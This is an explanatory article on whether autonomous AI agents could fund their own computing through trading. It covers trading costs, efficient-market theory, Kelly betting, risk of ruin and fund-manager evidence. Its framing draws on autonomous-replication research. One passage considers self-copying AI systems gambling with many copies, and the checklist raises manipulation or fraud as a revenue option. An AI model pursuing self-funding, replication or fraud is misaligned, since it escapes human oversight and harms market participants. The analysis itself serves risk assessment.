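# Whether autonomous AI agents could profit from financial and crypto trading

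## What it would mean for an AI agent to live off trading

An AI trading agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that reads market data, chooses what to buy or sell and sends the orders without a person approving each one. Such agents can trade shares, currencies and futures through a broker, or cryptocurrencies on exchanges that take orders directly from software. Hobbyists run them hoping for a second income, and start-ups run them in public contests, where they have mostly lost money (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). To live off trading, an agent would have to earn enough to pay for its own computing month after month, without anyone adding money to its account.

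### Where the question comes from

Safety researchers came to this question by studying autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench that splits this ability into four parts. One is obtaining the money or computing power the copies need. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of an evolutionary effect in which copies that make money more efficiently would tend to displace those that make less.

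*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence for AI agents. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and its expected revenue covers its costs. The company that hosts it can still switch it off, however much money it has. The upper two levels add copying and self-modification. A self-funding agent, then, is an AI system that must pay for its computing and other running costs from money it earns.

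Qu and colleagues list trading as one source of revenue alongside freelance work and online publishing, where one agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. Trading is appealing because it needs no customers and runs entirely through software. In crypto, the agent doesn't need a bank either, since whoever holds a wallet's keys controls its money. Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term, but they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods, and that the field lacks good benchmarks that count revenue and operating costs together.

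### From gross gain to net income

Their break-even condition is

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where R is revenue over some period. The costs on the right are inference (running the model itself), outside tools, rented servers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and the effort that goes to waste on failures and retries. This fits any line of work. A trader also has costs that grow with the amount it trades, and these vanish from sight if someone reports only "revenue", so it helps to write them out:

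net trading income = gross gain − fees − spread − price impact − financing − running costs

A market shows two prices. The bid is the highest price a buyer has posted, and the ask is the lowest price a seller has posted. The gap between them is the spread. Gross gain here means what the agent would gain if it could always trade at the midpoint between the bid and the ask. In practice it buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so it loses half the spread each way. Price impact is the further loss when an order is larger than the quantity available at the best price and has to take worse ones. Financing is interest on borrowed money or its equivalent. Fees include exchange or broker charges and blockchain transaction fees.

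A hypothetical agent with $10,000 makes 20 round trips in a month, using the whole account each time. A round trip is a purchase and the sale that closes it, so the agent trades $400,000 in all. The costs below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Item | Assumption | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gross gain | 15 basis points per round trip | +300 |
| Fees | 4 basis points each way | −160 |
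| Spread | 1 basis point each way | −40 |
| Price impact | half a basis point each way | −20 |
| Financing | flat sum | −10 |
| Running costs | one model call every 3 minutes, at 1 cent | −144 |
| Net trading income | | −74 |

The agent predicted prices well enough to make 3 percent in a month, but with $10,000 it still loses money after costs. With $100,000 and the same trades it would clear $556, if its larger orders didn't move prices any further, because the model's bill stays the same while everything else grows tenfold. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about one dollar an hour for one cheap system, which would come to $720 a month and increase the loss at $10,000 to $650.

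Real agents have run into the same problem. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes trial runs by Nof1, a start-up that runs a trading contest for language models called Alpha Arena. Trading costs dominated the early results because the models traded too often and took tiny gains that fees erased. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions with explicit exit plans, and let the models use leverage.

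### One trade, from prompt to fill

Leverage means holding a position larger than the money put up for it. Alpha Arena's first season, in October and November 2025, used perpetual futures, which are crypto contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Periodic funding payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the asset's. When the funding rate is positive, those betting on a rise (the longs) pay those betting on a fall (the shorts). If losses use up nearly all the money behind a leveraged position, the exchange closes it by force, which is called liquidation.

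Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each. Its harness, the software that gives a model data and tools, sets its limits and handles its orders, sent each model a new prompt every two to three minutes. At 10:10 New York time on October 19, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave bitcoin's price as $107,982.50. It also included the last ten midpoint prices at three-minute intervals, moving averages and momentum indicators calculated from past prices, and the funding rate, but no news. The prompt listed the account's total value as $10,258.87, with $8,308.94 free and one open position in another coin, XRP.

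The model produced a page of reasoning in which it kept the XRP position, interpreted bitcoin's recent prices as upward momentum, and proposed using 40 percent of the free cash for a position at 20 times leverage. It then returned a structured order to buy 0.62 bitcoin, with a stop-loss at $106,361 (an instruction to sell if the price fell that far), a profit target of $111,000, a condition for abandoning the plan, and a confidence score of 0.72.

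The cost of such an order depends partly on its type. A trader who posts a limit order sets a price and waits for others to trade against it, and is called a liquidity provider. A trader who sends a market order, called a taker, accepts whatever prices others have posted and pays the spread. Claude's order filled at $108,026, $43.50 above the price in the prompt, or about $27 on the whole position. The spread, price impact and market movement while the model was computing could all have contributed to that gap, and Nof1's record does not separate them.

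The position was now worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. The liquidation price was $103,972, less than 4 percent below the entry price. If the price had fallen 1.5 percent to the stop-loss, the agent would have lost about $1,030, a tenth of its money. Leverage also increases fees as well as gains. At the invented fee of 4 basis points each way, opening and closing the position costs about $54, or half a percent of the account.

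Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness prompted the model to review the position 443 times, and each time the model kept it open. A self-funding agent would have had to pay for every one of those calls. When bitcoin crossed $111,000, the exit order triggered automatically and closed the trade with a gain of about $1,840 before fees and funding.

### Alpha, beta and the Sharpe ratio

Anyone who held 0.62 bitcoin through those hours made roughly the same money, with or without a language model. To credit a trader with skill one has to take out what the market would have paid anyway:

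return above the risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market return above the risk-free rate) + noise

The risk-free rate is what short-term government debt pays. Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market would have earned. Fuller versions of the equation also subtract what its exposure to known styles of investing would have earned.

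The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* reports that software engineer Jake Nesler's agent returned about 7 percent in 30 days on a simulated account, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5 percent. Greater market exposure could explain most of the 2.5-point difference. Nesler had repeatedly pushed the agent towards riskier trades, and if its beta was, say, 1.5, market exposure alone would account for 6.75 of the 7 points (leaving the risk-free rate aside).

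The Sharpe ratio adjusts returns for the size of their swings. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually per year. Claude's prompt listed a Sharpe ratio of 0.018 at the entry and 0.026 shortly before the exit, but didn't name the period. A ratio calculated on returns over a few minutes is not comparable with a yearly one.

An agent with enough capital could live off beta, the return from market exposure, but it would then be investing rather than trading. An index fund provides that exposure at very low cost and without a model call every three minutes, so an agent that trades has to cover its trading costs from alpha, the return beyond what market exposure provides.

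### Why alpha should be scarce

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) gives the classic account of why an edge is hard to find. It calls a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition brings this about. Traders who see a sign that an asset will be worth more buy it, and their buying raises the price until the sign is no longer useful. In Fama's notation, if Φ is the information at hand and r is the next period's return, the surprise r − E(r | Φ) averages zero given Φ, so no trading rule that uses only Φ has an expected return above the normal return for its risk. Under this hypothesis, a trader without an edge earns, on average, the normal return minus trading costs.

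The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what information Φ includes. The weak form covers past prices, and Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* extends it to other market-based indicators. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form adds private information. Everything in Claude's prompt was weak-form information, so Alpha Arena's models were betting against the weak form, the least demanding of the three. An agent that also reads the news is betting against the semi-strong form.

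Fama found no important evidence against the first two forms and only limited evidence against the third, though he also called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. One of the exceptions he reports comes from tests of a filter rule, which buys after a price has risen by a given percentage from a low, holds until it has fallen by that percentage from a later high, then sells and bets on a further fall. With filters of 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the rule beat simply holding the shares by a substantial margin before commissions. But it traded so often that a cost of about 0.1 percent per round trip, the minimum even for members of the New York Stock Exchange, wiped out the advantage. These tests used American shares in the middle of the twentieth century, so they are weak evidence of how efficient a crypto exchange is now. The point about costs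 is more relevant, since the invented agent above fails for the same reason.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a paradox that would arise if prices reflected all information. Gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all of it, traders who paid for it would earn nothing extra and would stop paying. Prices would then contain no information, and gathering it would become profitable again.

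Their way out is what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". An asset's payoff u is the sum of a part θ, which a trader can learn at a cost c, and a part nobody can foresee. Those who do not pay can only watch the price P, and random changes in the asset's supply keep them from reading θ off it exactly. As more traders buy the information, the price gives more of it away and the advantage of having paid shrinks. The process stops when paying and not paying are equally attractive:

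e^(ac) × √( Var(u | θ) / Var(u | P) ) = 1

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, and the two variances measure the uncertainty that remains for a trader who bought the information and for one who saw only the price. Informed traders' extra gains are just enough to cover the cost of the information, c. When c falls, the two variances move closer together, so cheap information brings only a small advantage. If language models make it cheaper for everyone to read company filings and news, which seems plausible, this economic model predicts a smaller reward for reading them.

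Grossman and Stiglitz proved their results only for a convenient case in which payoffs are normally distributed and traders have the same preferences and costs. In real markets costs differ. It seems fair to infer that a trader who pays less than its rivals for the same information keeps the difference, and that one who pays more loses money, however good its forecasts are. The model also depends on random supply, without which trading stops. Economists often use noise traders, people who trade for reasons other than information about value, to supply this randomness. Dow and Gorton (2006) acknowledge in *Noise Traders* that theorists hypothesised them to solve problems of this kind.

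*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows, without a theory of information, that the average actively managed dollar earns less after costs than the average passively managed one. Passive investors hold every security in proportion to its share of the market, and all other investors are active. The market's return is the weighted average of the two groups' returns. Since the passive group earns exactly the market return before costs, the active group as a whole must earn it too. Active investors then pay more for research and trading.

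Some active managers can still win. Sharpe adds that they must manage a minority of the active money, but this does not strictly follow, because very heavy losses by a few could offset small gains by many. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) raises the better-known objection that Sharpe's equality assumes a market portfolio that never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers revise their lists, so even passive investors must trade regularly. Active traders can profit by taking the other side of those trades, which Sharpe had allowed for in some form in a footnote. This improves the active group's prospects, but its gains come at the expense of passive investors.

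Unlike shareholders, traders of perpetual futures can't all gain when the market rises, because every long position is matched by a short one. Before fees, one side's gains equal the other's losses, including funding payments. Traders as a group therefore lose the amount they pay in fees.

All of these arguments allow for a profitable trading agent, but its profit needs an identifiable source. That source may be an advantage, such as earlier information, lower fees, a faster connection or enough capital to sit through a loss. It may also be someone who accepts a worse price for a reason, such as an index fund that has to trade on a known date, a business hedging a risk or a gambler. A subscription to a good language model is unlikely to provide such an advantage, because competitors can buy the same one. Jay Malavia, co-founder of the trading-terminal company Kairos, made a similar point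 to the Los Angeles Times, saying that a firm with a working trading bot would not hand it out.

### The checks, in order

Someone who has to judge a claim that an agent lives off trading, or soon could, can work through these questions:

1. How much capital does it start with, is that enough to cover its bills at a believable return, and how likely is it to go broke first?
2. How have people fared who tried the same thing, both professionals and individuals at home?
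3. Who is on the other side? In ordinary markets these include quantitative and high-frequency firms, and on blockchains bots that profit from the order of transactions.
4. Could luck explain the result, or a test that let the model see information from after the date of the decision?
5. What have language models earned with real money, in stocks, currencies and crypto and in prediction markets, once someone has subtracted all the costs?
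6. Can others manipulate the agent, or learn its habits and trade against them?
7. Would it do better to stop trading and collect a yield from staking, lending or providing liquidity?
8. If honest trading does not pay, would manipulation or fraud, after counting the chance of getting caught?

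## How much starting capital an agent needs and how likely it is to lose it

An agent that lives off trading without using up its capital needs each year's profit to cover that year's bills:

capital needed = yearly running cost ÷ net yearly return

The return here is net of fees, spread, price impact and financing, but not of the cost of running the model, because the numerator already includes that cost. Suppose running the model costs $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. This is somewhat more than Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap system, which costs a dollar an hour, or $8,760 a year.

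| Net yearly return | Capital needed to pay $12,000 a year | What $10,000 earns in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $240,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $120,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $60,000 | $2,000 |

With $10,000, the sum each model received in Alpha Arena, the agent would need to make 120 percent a year. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, the mathematician and money manager Edward Thorp (2006) roughly estimates the yearly return of the S&P 500 at 11 percent. He also reports that shares in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway grew by about 27 percent a year from 1964 to 1998. Even at Berkshire's rate, the agent would need about $44,000.

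### What each decision costs

The cost of model calls depends heavily on how the agent works. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates the yearly cost as trading days × decisions per day × cost per request. Crypto markets never close, so an agent trading crypto may have to pay for model calls 365 days a year.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 test by the DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that runs fleets of trading agents. The group replayed 416 situations recorded from live trading to each of three models and scored each choice by how far its result fell short of the best achievable one. The models' average shortfalls lay between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points, with no statistically significant difference. The test cost $8.25 for qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 for Claude Fable 5, or 2.0 and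 48.9 cents each time if a situation counts as one decision.

One decision every 15 minutes makes 4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 a year, so the yearly cost is about $700 with the cheap model and about $17,000 with the expensive one. On a $10,000 account that is 7 percent or 171 percent of the capital, before the agent has paid for a server or data. Slower trading reduces the bill in proportion:

| One decision every | Decisions a year | qwen3.7-plus | Claude Fable 5 |
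|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 175,200 | $3,475 | $85,750 |
| 15 minutes | 35,040 | $695 | $17,150 |
| hour | 8,760 | $174 | $4,288 |
| 4 hours | 2,190 | $43 | $1,072 |
| day | 365 | $7 | $179 |

Running a cheap model that decides every four hours costs less than half a percent of a $10,000 account, so inference costs need not make a small agent fail. But an agent that decides this infrequently can't use signals that fade within minutes.

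The replay does not show that the cheap model trades well. When the experimenters removed the option of doing nothing, the models' picks ranked about where random picks would. The replay also used frozen situations, so it cannot show what either model would earn in a live market. A better model might still outperform the cheap one over longer horizons, but these 416 decisions gave no reason to pay 25 times as much.

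Other measurements fall in a similar range. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, a round of predictions on about seven markets with web search costs 2 to 30 cents, depending on the model. On one benchmark in *MemTrial* (2026), a draft decision from the small model gpt-4.1-mini costs only 0.6 cents, but the portfolio agent makes eight drafts each time, which brings the total to about 5 cents. Much of the cost comes from the text the model reads. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, models read roughly 4,600 to 20,300 tokens (word fragments) per call, depending on the task, and between 2 and 78 times as many tokens as they wrote. A harness can therefore save money by sending the same model less market data.

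### How much of the bankroll to bet

Returns also vary from year to year, and the size of the agent's bets determines whether it survives the bad years. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of winning each even-money coin toss, betting everything every time maximises its expected money but gives it only a 0.6 percent chance of surviving ten tosses. Betting the minimum is safest but earns almost nothing. In 1956 John Kelly proposed a rule for betting between these extremes to maximise the bankroll's average growth rate. Thorp learned of it from the information theorist Claude Shannon in 1960 and used it first in blackjack, then in the securities markets.

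The rule follows from the way gains compound. An account that gains 50 percent and then loses 50 percent ends at 75 percent of where it began, although its average return was zero. Let f be the size of the risky position as a fraction of the bankroll (above 1 means leverage), μ the asset's expected yearly return, σ its yearly standard deviation and r the risk-free rate. The bankroll then earns r + f(μ − r) on average, with a variance of f²σ². Compound growth depends on the logarithm of wealth, and for small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, so the swings take away half their variance:

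growth rate = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2

The growth rate peaks where its slope is zero, at μ − r − fσ² = 0. The Kelly fraction is therefore

f* = (μ − r)/σ²

or excess return divided by variance. With Thorp's rough figures for the S&P 500 (an 11 percent return, a 6 percent risk-free rate and a standard deviation of 15 percent), f* is 0.05/0.0225, about 2.2. If the trader has to borrow at 8 percent, it falls to 1.3. A cryptocurrency with the same five-point excess return and a standard deviation of 60 percent would justify a position of only 14 percent of the account. For such a coin, a position of six and a half times the account, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's in Alpha Arena, would be a full Kelly bet only if the expected excess return was running at 234 percent a year while the trade was open.

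Many traders bet only a share c of the Kelly fraction f*, which makes their growth above the risk-free rate c(2 − c) times its maximum. Thorp also gives the chance that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value, which is x^(2/c − 1) when the risk-free rate is zero. The chance of the bankroll ever halving is therefore 50 percent at full Kelly (c = 1) and 12.5 percent at half Kelly (c = ½).

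| Share of Kelly | Excess growth, as share of the maximum | Chance of ever halving |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 44% | 0.8% |
| half | 75% | 12.5% |
| full | 100% | 50% |
| one and a half | 75% | 79% |
| twice | 0 | certain |

Overestimating its edge is therefore dangerous for an agent. If it believes its edge is twice as large as it really is and bets full Kelly on that belief, it is betting twice Kelly. Its bankroll then doesn't grow, despite the real edge, and only swings more and more widely. If it overestimates the edge threefold, its bankroll shrinks towards zero. An agent that underestimates its edge by half loses only a quarter of its growth.

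Thorp expects traders to err on the high side. A rule that someone found by searching old data may owe its record partly to the search, and rules that do work attract money, which wears the edge away. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) turns this uncertainty into a formula. The best share of Kelly to bet on a raw estimate is

S²/(S² + τ²)

where S is the typical size of the true Sharpe ratio and τ the typical error in estimating it. The error in a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of results. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and one year of results should then bet half Kelly, and with three months of results only a fifth.

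Zvi (2018) recommends betting 25 to 50 percent of Kelly when the owner can't replenish the bankroll, as is the case for a self-funding agent. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) proposes limiting the chance of a large loss directly, for instance to at most a 10 percent chance of ever being down more than 30 percent. Under Thorp's formula, to meet this limit an agent could bet at most about 27 percent of Kelly, which is within Zvi's range and would keep a little under half of the maximum growth.

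These formulas assume that prices move smoothly and that the trader can adjust at every moment. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 23 percent. An investor with $1 of their own money and $1 of borrowed money in the index would have had 54 cents left. Thorp's figures for Berkshire gave a Kelly leverage of 6.2, which he advised against. At that leverage, the same fall would have cost 143 percent of the account. *Awareness of crash risk improves Kelly strategies in simulated financial time series* (2020) found that, in simulated markets with crashes, a growing share of ordinary Kelly strategies went bankrupt as leverage was introduced.

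*KellyBench* (2026) gave frontier language models a bankroll to bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football and told them to maximise its long-term growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best lost an average of 8 percent, and many went broke in some runs. It's hard to say how much of the loss came from betting the wrong amounts, because the models may have had no advantage over the bookmaker's odds, in which case they should have bet nothing.

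### The risk of ruin when there are bills to pay

On paper a Kelly bettor never quite reaches zero, because the bets shrink along with the bankroll. Bills don't shrink. For an agent that makes bets of a fixed size and pays its costs out of the same account, the risk of ruin is

exp(−2mW/s²)

where W is the bankroll, m the expected yearly profit after all bills, and s the standard deviation of yearly profit in dollars.

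To lose $20,000, the agent must first lose $10,000 and then another $10,000. Because its bets stay the same size, the odds are the same both times and the probabilities multiply. The risk of ruin for a starting bankroll W must therefore have the form exp(−kW) for some k. The risk of ruin at any moment must also equal its expected value a moment later. For a bankroll that gains m a year on average with variance s², this requires −km + k²s²/2 = 0, which gives k = 2m/s².

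An agent with $10,000 might earn $1,695 a year from trading, a good return of 17 percent, with a standard deviation of $5,000. If it consults qwen3.7-plus every 15 minutes for $695 a year and has no other costs, m is $1,000. The risk of ruin is then exp(−2 × 1,000 × 10,000/5,000²) = exp(−0.8), or about 45 percent. Below, the trading profit stays the same and only the model's bill changes, which favors the slower schedules.

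| Model and pace | Profit after bills (m) | Risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| No model costs | $1,695 | 26% |
| qwen3.7-plus every 15 minutes | $1,000 | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5 every 4 hours | $623 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 every hour | −$2,593 | certain |

When m is zero or negative, the agent is certain to be ruined eventually, although it may take years. This is true even when m is exactly zero and the agent breaks even on average, because a random walk with no upward drift eventually falls to any given level.

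Making smaller bets, the usual way to reduce risk, works poorly here. Halving the agent's positions cuts its trading profit to about $848 but leaves the bill at $695, so the risk of ruin rises from 45 to 61 percent. The safest fixed bet size makes trading profit twice the bill. The risk of ruin is then exp(−S²W/2B), where S is the Sharpe ratio (with the risk-free rate taken as zero), W the starting capital and B the yearly bill. The agent above has a Sharpe ratio of 0.34, so its risk of ruin is at least 44 percent at any fixed bet size.

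The same expression gives a higher capital requirement than the table at the start because it allows for bad years. With a $12,000 bill and a Sharpe ratio of 1, an agent that starts with $10,000 has at least a 66 percent risk of ruin. To reduce that risk to 5 percent, it needs about $72,000, or about $288,000 if its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

### Starting small and compounding

The agent would still need $120,000 at the outset even if it planned to reinvest its profits. Each year the bankroll changes by return × bankroll − bills, so it grows only if it already exceeds bills ÷ return, which is the capital formula again. Below that level it shrinks, and either change speeds up every year. An agent with $10,000 and bills of $12,000 a year runs out of money after ten months if it earns nothing, and a steady 20 percent return gives it one more month.

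A cheap agent can earn more than it spends, even with little capital. At a 20 percent annual return, $3,475 covers a yearly bill of $695, so $10,000 would grow. It would take about 12 years to reach $60,000, which is enough to cover a $12,000 bill. At 10 percent, the agent would need $120,000, which would take about 38 years to reach. So an agent could compound a small stake if it spends almost nothing and keeps a dependable edge for decades.

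An agent with a real edge may also lose half its capital before it reaches its target. Under Thorp's formula, a full-Kelly bettor with an edge and no bills has a 52 percent chance of turning $10,000 into $120,000 before falling to $5,000. A half-Kelly bettor has an 87.5 percent chance but grows more slowly. An agent with no edge that makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 12 chance of reaching $120,000 before it loses everything, because fair bets keep its expected wealth at $10,000, which is what a 1 in 12 chance of $120,000 is worth. Fees and bills lower both its expected wealth and its chance of reaching the target.

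### Many copies, a few survivors

An AI system that can copy itself might accept those odds and let many copies gamble, but its chance of success depends heavily on where the copies' money comes from. If ten copies split one $10,000 stake, each has $1,000 and must multiply it by 120. Without an edge, each copy succeeds at most 1 time in 120, so the chance that any of the ten succeeds is still at most 1 in 12.

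If a hundred copies of an agent start with $10,000 each and make fair, independent bets until they reach $120,000 or lose everything, about eight will reach $120,000 on average, and at least one almost certainly will. But the copies start with $1 million in total, which is enough to give eight agents $120,000 each without any trading. The chance that at least one copy survives is higher only because someone has put in more capital. After fees and bills, the expected number of survivors is lower than if the owner had divided the money among eight agents.

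The argument is much stronger when the agents have a real edge. Suppose a thousand copies each bet everything, ten times in a row, on the coin that wins 60 percent of the time. About six survive, each with 1,024 times its stake, and the group's total money grows on average to 6.2 times the starting amount. Kelly betting on the same coin would have grown it on average to about 1.5 times. Betting far above Kelly can therefore make sense if only the group's total money matters, not what happens to any one member.

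That result depends on the copies betting independently, but copies of one model that read the same data will often make the same trade. In a DXRG contest with real money in early 2026, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. If all thousand copies bet on the same tosses, the expected total is unchanged, but there is a 99.4 percent chance that none survives.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggested that copies which earn more would displace those which earn less. This would improve the population only if the winners passed on whatever made them win. A copy that won by luck can pass on its code and money, but its successors won't inherit its luck. The lucky copy could stop trading, put $120,000 into an index fund and pay an annual bill of $12,000 for as long as the fund returned 10 percent a year. If it keeps trading without an edge, its expected profit after bills is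 negative, and ruin is again certain.

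## How professional and individual traders have fared

How much capital an agent needs depends on the return it can earn, and the best evidence of realistic returns comes from human traders. Mutual funds have the longest record. They employ full-time managers and analysts to invest savers' pooled money, and they publish their results, so economists have decades of data for testing whether the managers can pick shares well.

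### Fund managers against the market

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, fitted the alpha-and-beta equation to 115 American funds, using 10 to 20 years of returns for each. The average beta was 0.84, so a plain comparison with an index would have been unfair to the funds. The average alpha was −1.1 percent a year after expenses and −0.4 percent with management expenses added back, so the managers' choices did not recover their brokerage commissions.

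Three of the 115 funds had an alpha significantly above zero. Chance alone would have produced five or six such results if no manager had any skill. The sample probably overstated the industry's performance because it included only funds with records for all of 1955 to 1964, which excluded those that closed early.

Even if fund managers do poorly on average, a minority may be skilled, and those managers should keep outperforming. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, looked for such managers among 1,892 funds between 1962 and 1993, including the third that had closed by the end of the period. Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the past year, then followed each group for another year. The top group beat the bottom one by about 8 percentage points, which could be a sign of skill.

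Most of that gap had other causes. Carhart attributed 4.6 points to the kinds of shares the funds held: shares in small companies, shares that were cheap relative to book value, and shares that had risen over the past year. Differences in expenses explained another 0.7 points, and trading costs 1 point. The rest came almost entirely from the very worst funds, which continued to do badly.

Shares that had risen tended to keep rising for a while, an effect known as momentum. This effect matters most here because any program could follow the simple rule of buying shares that have risen. The winning funds seem to have held many of these shares by accident. Funds that appeared to pursue momentum on purpose did no better after trading costs, which Carhart put at about 0.95 percent of the value of each trade. More than 80 percent of the funds in the top group changed every year.

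Even the weak persistence that Carhart found in mutual fund returns has faded. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (Choi and Zhao, 2021) reproduced his result for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence between 1994 and 2018.

### What luck alone would produce

One year's return is mostly noise, so persistence tests that rank funds by it may be unable to distinguish skilled managers from lucky ones. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, therefore used each fund's whole history. They tested whether the results of 3,156 American funds between January 1984 and September 2006 varied more than they would by luck alone.

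The economist John Cochrane explains in his teaching notes how much funds' average returns should differ by luck alone. If a fund's yearly return has a standard deviation of σ, luck makes the averages of different funds over T years differ by about σ/√T. With a σ of 15 percentage points and ten years of results, that is 4.7 points a year, even if every manager is equally good. A wider spread is evidence that some managers are unusually good or unusually bad.

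Fama and French used a bootstrap, which builds simulated histories from real ones, to measure the spread in results that luck alone would produce. They estimated each fund's alpha, allowing for its exposure to the market and to small and cheap companies, and then subtracted it from every month's return. This kept the usual swings in the fund's returns but set its true alpha to exactly zero.

Fama and French next drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, so some months came up several times and others never, and re-estimated every fund's alpha on the months drawn. Any alpha that appeared was due to luck. They used the same months for every fund, which preserved the tendency of many funds to do well or badly together. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

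To compare funds with track records of different lengths, they divided each alpha by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic. The table compares the simulated t-statistics with those of the real funds, from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

| Percentile of funds | Luck alone | Real funds after expenses | Real funds before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
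| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

A manager whose true alpha is zero after expenses has just enough skill to cover costs. Nearly all the real funds did worse than simulated funds with that level of skill. Around the 90th percentile, about 90 percent of the simulation runs gave a better result than the real funds did. Those real funds had still beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year for as long as they were in the sample, which most investors would take as proof of talent. Only the top 3 percent or so of real funds matched the simulation, and even they fell slightly short when Fama and French also allowed for momentum.

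Before expenses, the real funds' results were more spread out at both ends than luck could explain, so some managers have skill and others hurt their funds' returns. To estimate the size of these effects, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas drawn from a bell curve centered on zero and widened the curve until the simulated results resembled the real ones. The best fit was a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year, which implies that one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25 percent a year and about one in forty has a true alpha above 2.5 percent.

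An agent as good as that one manager in forty would earn $250 a year more on $10,000 than an index fund with the same exposure. That would cover the $174 a year it costs to consult qwen3.7-plus every hour, but not the $695 it costs to consult it every 15 minutes. To cover a $12,000 annual bill from this extra return alone, the agent would need $480,000 in capital.

Economists still dispute how well the bootstrap works. Kosowski and colleagues (2006) used a version that draws months separately for each fund, and found more skill than Fama and French did. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, applied both versions to British share funds. The average manager could not outperform after fees under either version. Before fees, 95 percent of managers failed to beat luck under the Kosowski version, and all failed under Fama and French's.

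In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2022), Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu conclude that the Kosowski version too often finds skill where none exists, while Fama and French's can miss funds with a large true alpha. The skilled minority may therefore be somewhat bigger than Fama and French thought, but the typical manager's alpha after costs is negative on either method.

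### The newest scorecards

Recent results look similar. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67 percent of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79 percent in 2025. Their employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, licenses its indices to passive funds, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026), which measures active funds against real passive funds, also finds that few succeed, with only 21 percent surviving and beating their passive rivals over the ten years through 2025.

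A fund's results depend heavily on where it invests. Among American funds that buy large, fast-growing companies, InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) gives a success rate of 5 percent over ten years and less than 1 percent over twenty. By contrast, only 38 percent of emerging-market funds trailed their index in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that an agent would do better in less crowded markets, because six months is a short time and some funds win by holding shares outside their benchmark. Ganti and colleagues suggest this happened with funds that buy small foreign companies, because those funds could move into larger companies when larger ones did better.

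An agent trading its own money pays no management fee, so professional managers' results after fees understate its chances. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* also gives results before fees, which are a closer comparison. Before fees, 67 percent of institutional accounts invested in large American companies still trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, as did 75 percent of wrap accounts, which a manager runs for a client at an all-in fee.

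From 2021 to 2025, American share funds stayed in the top quarter about as often as they would have by chance. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) calls it striking that only 0.46 percent of the funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025. If rankings were random, each fund would have a one-in-four chance each year, and 0.39 percent would stay there for four more years. The low figure is therefore no sign that winning managers became worse.

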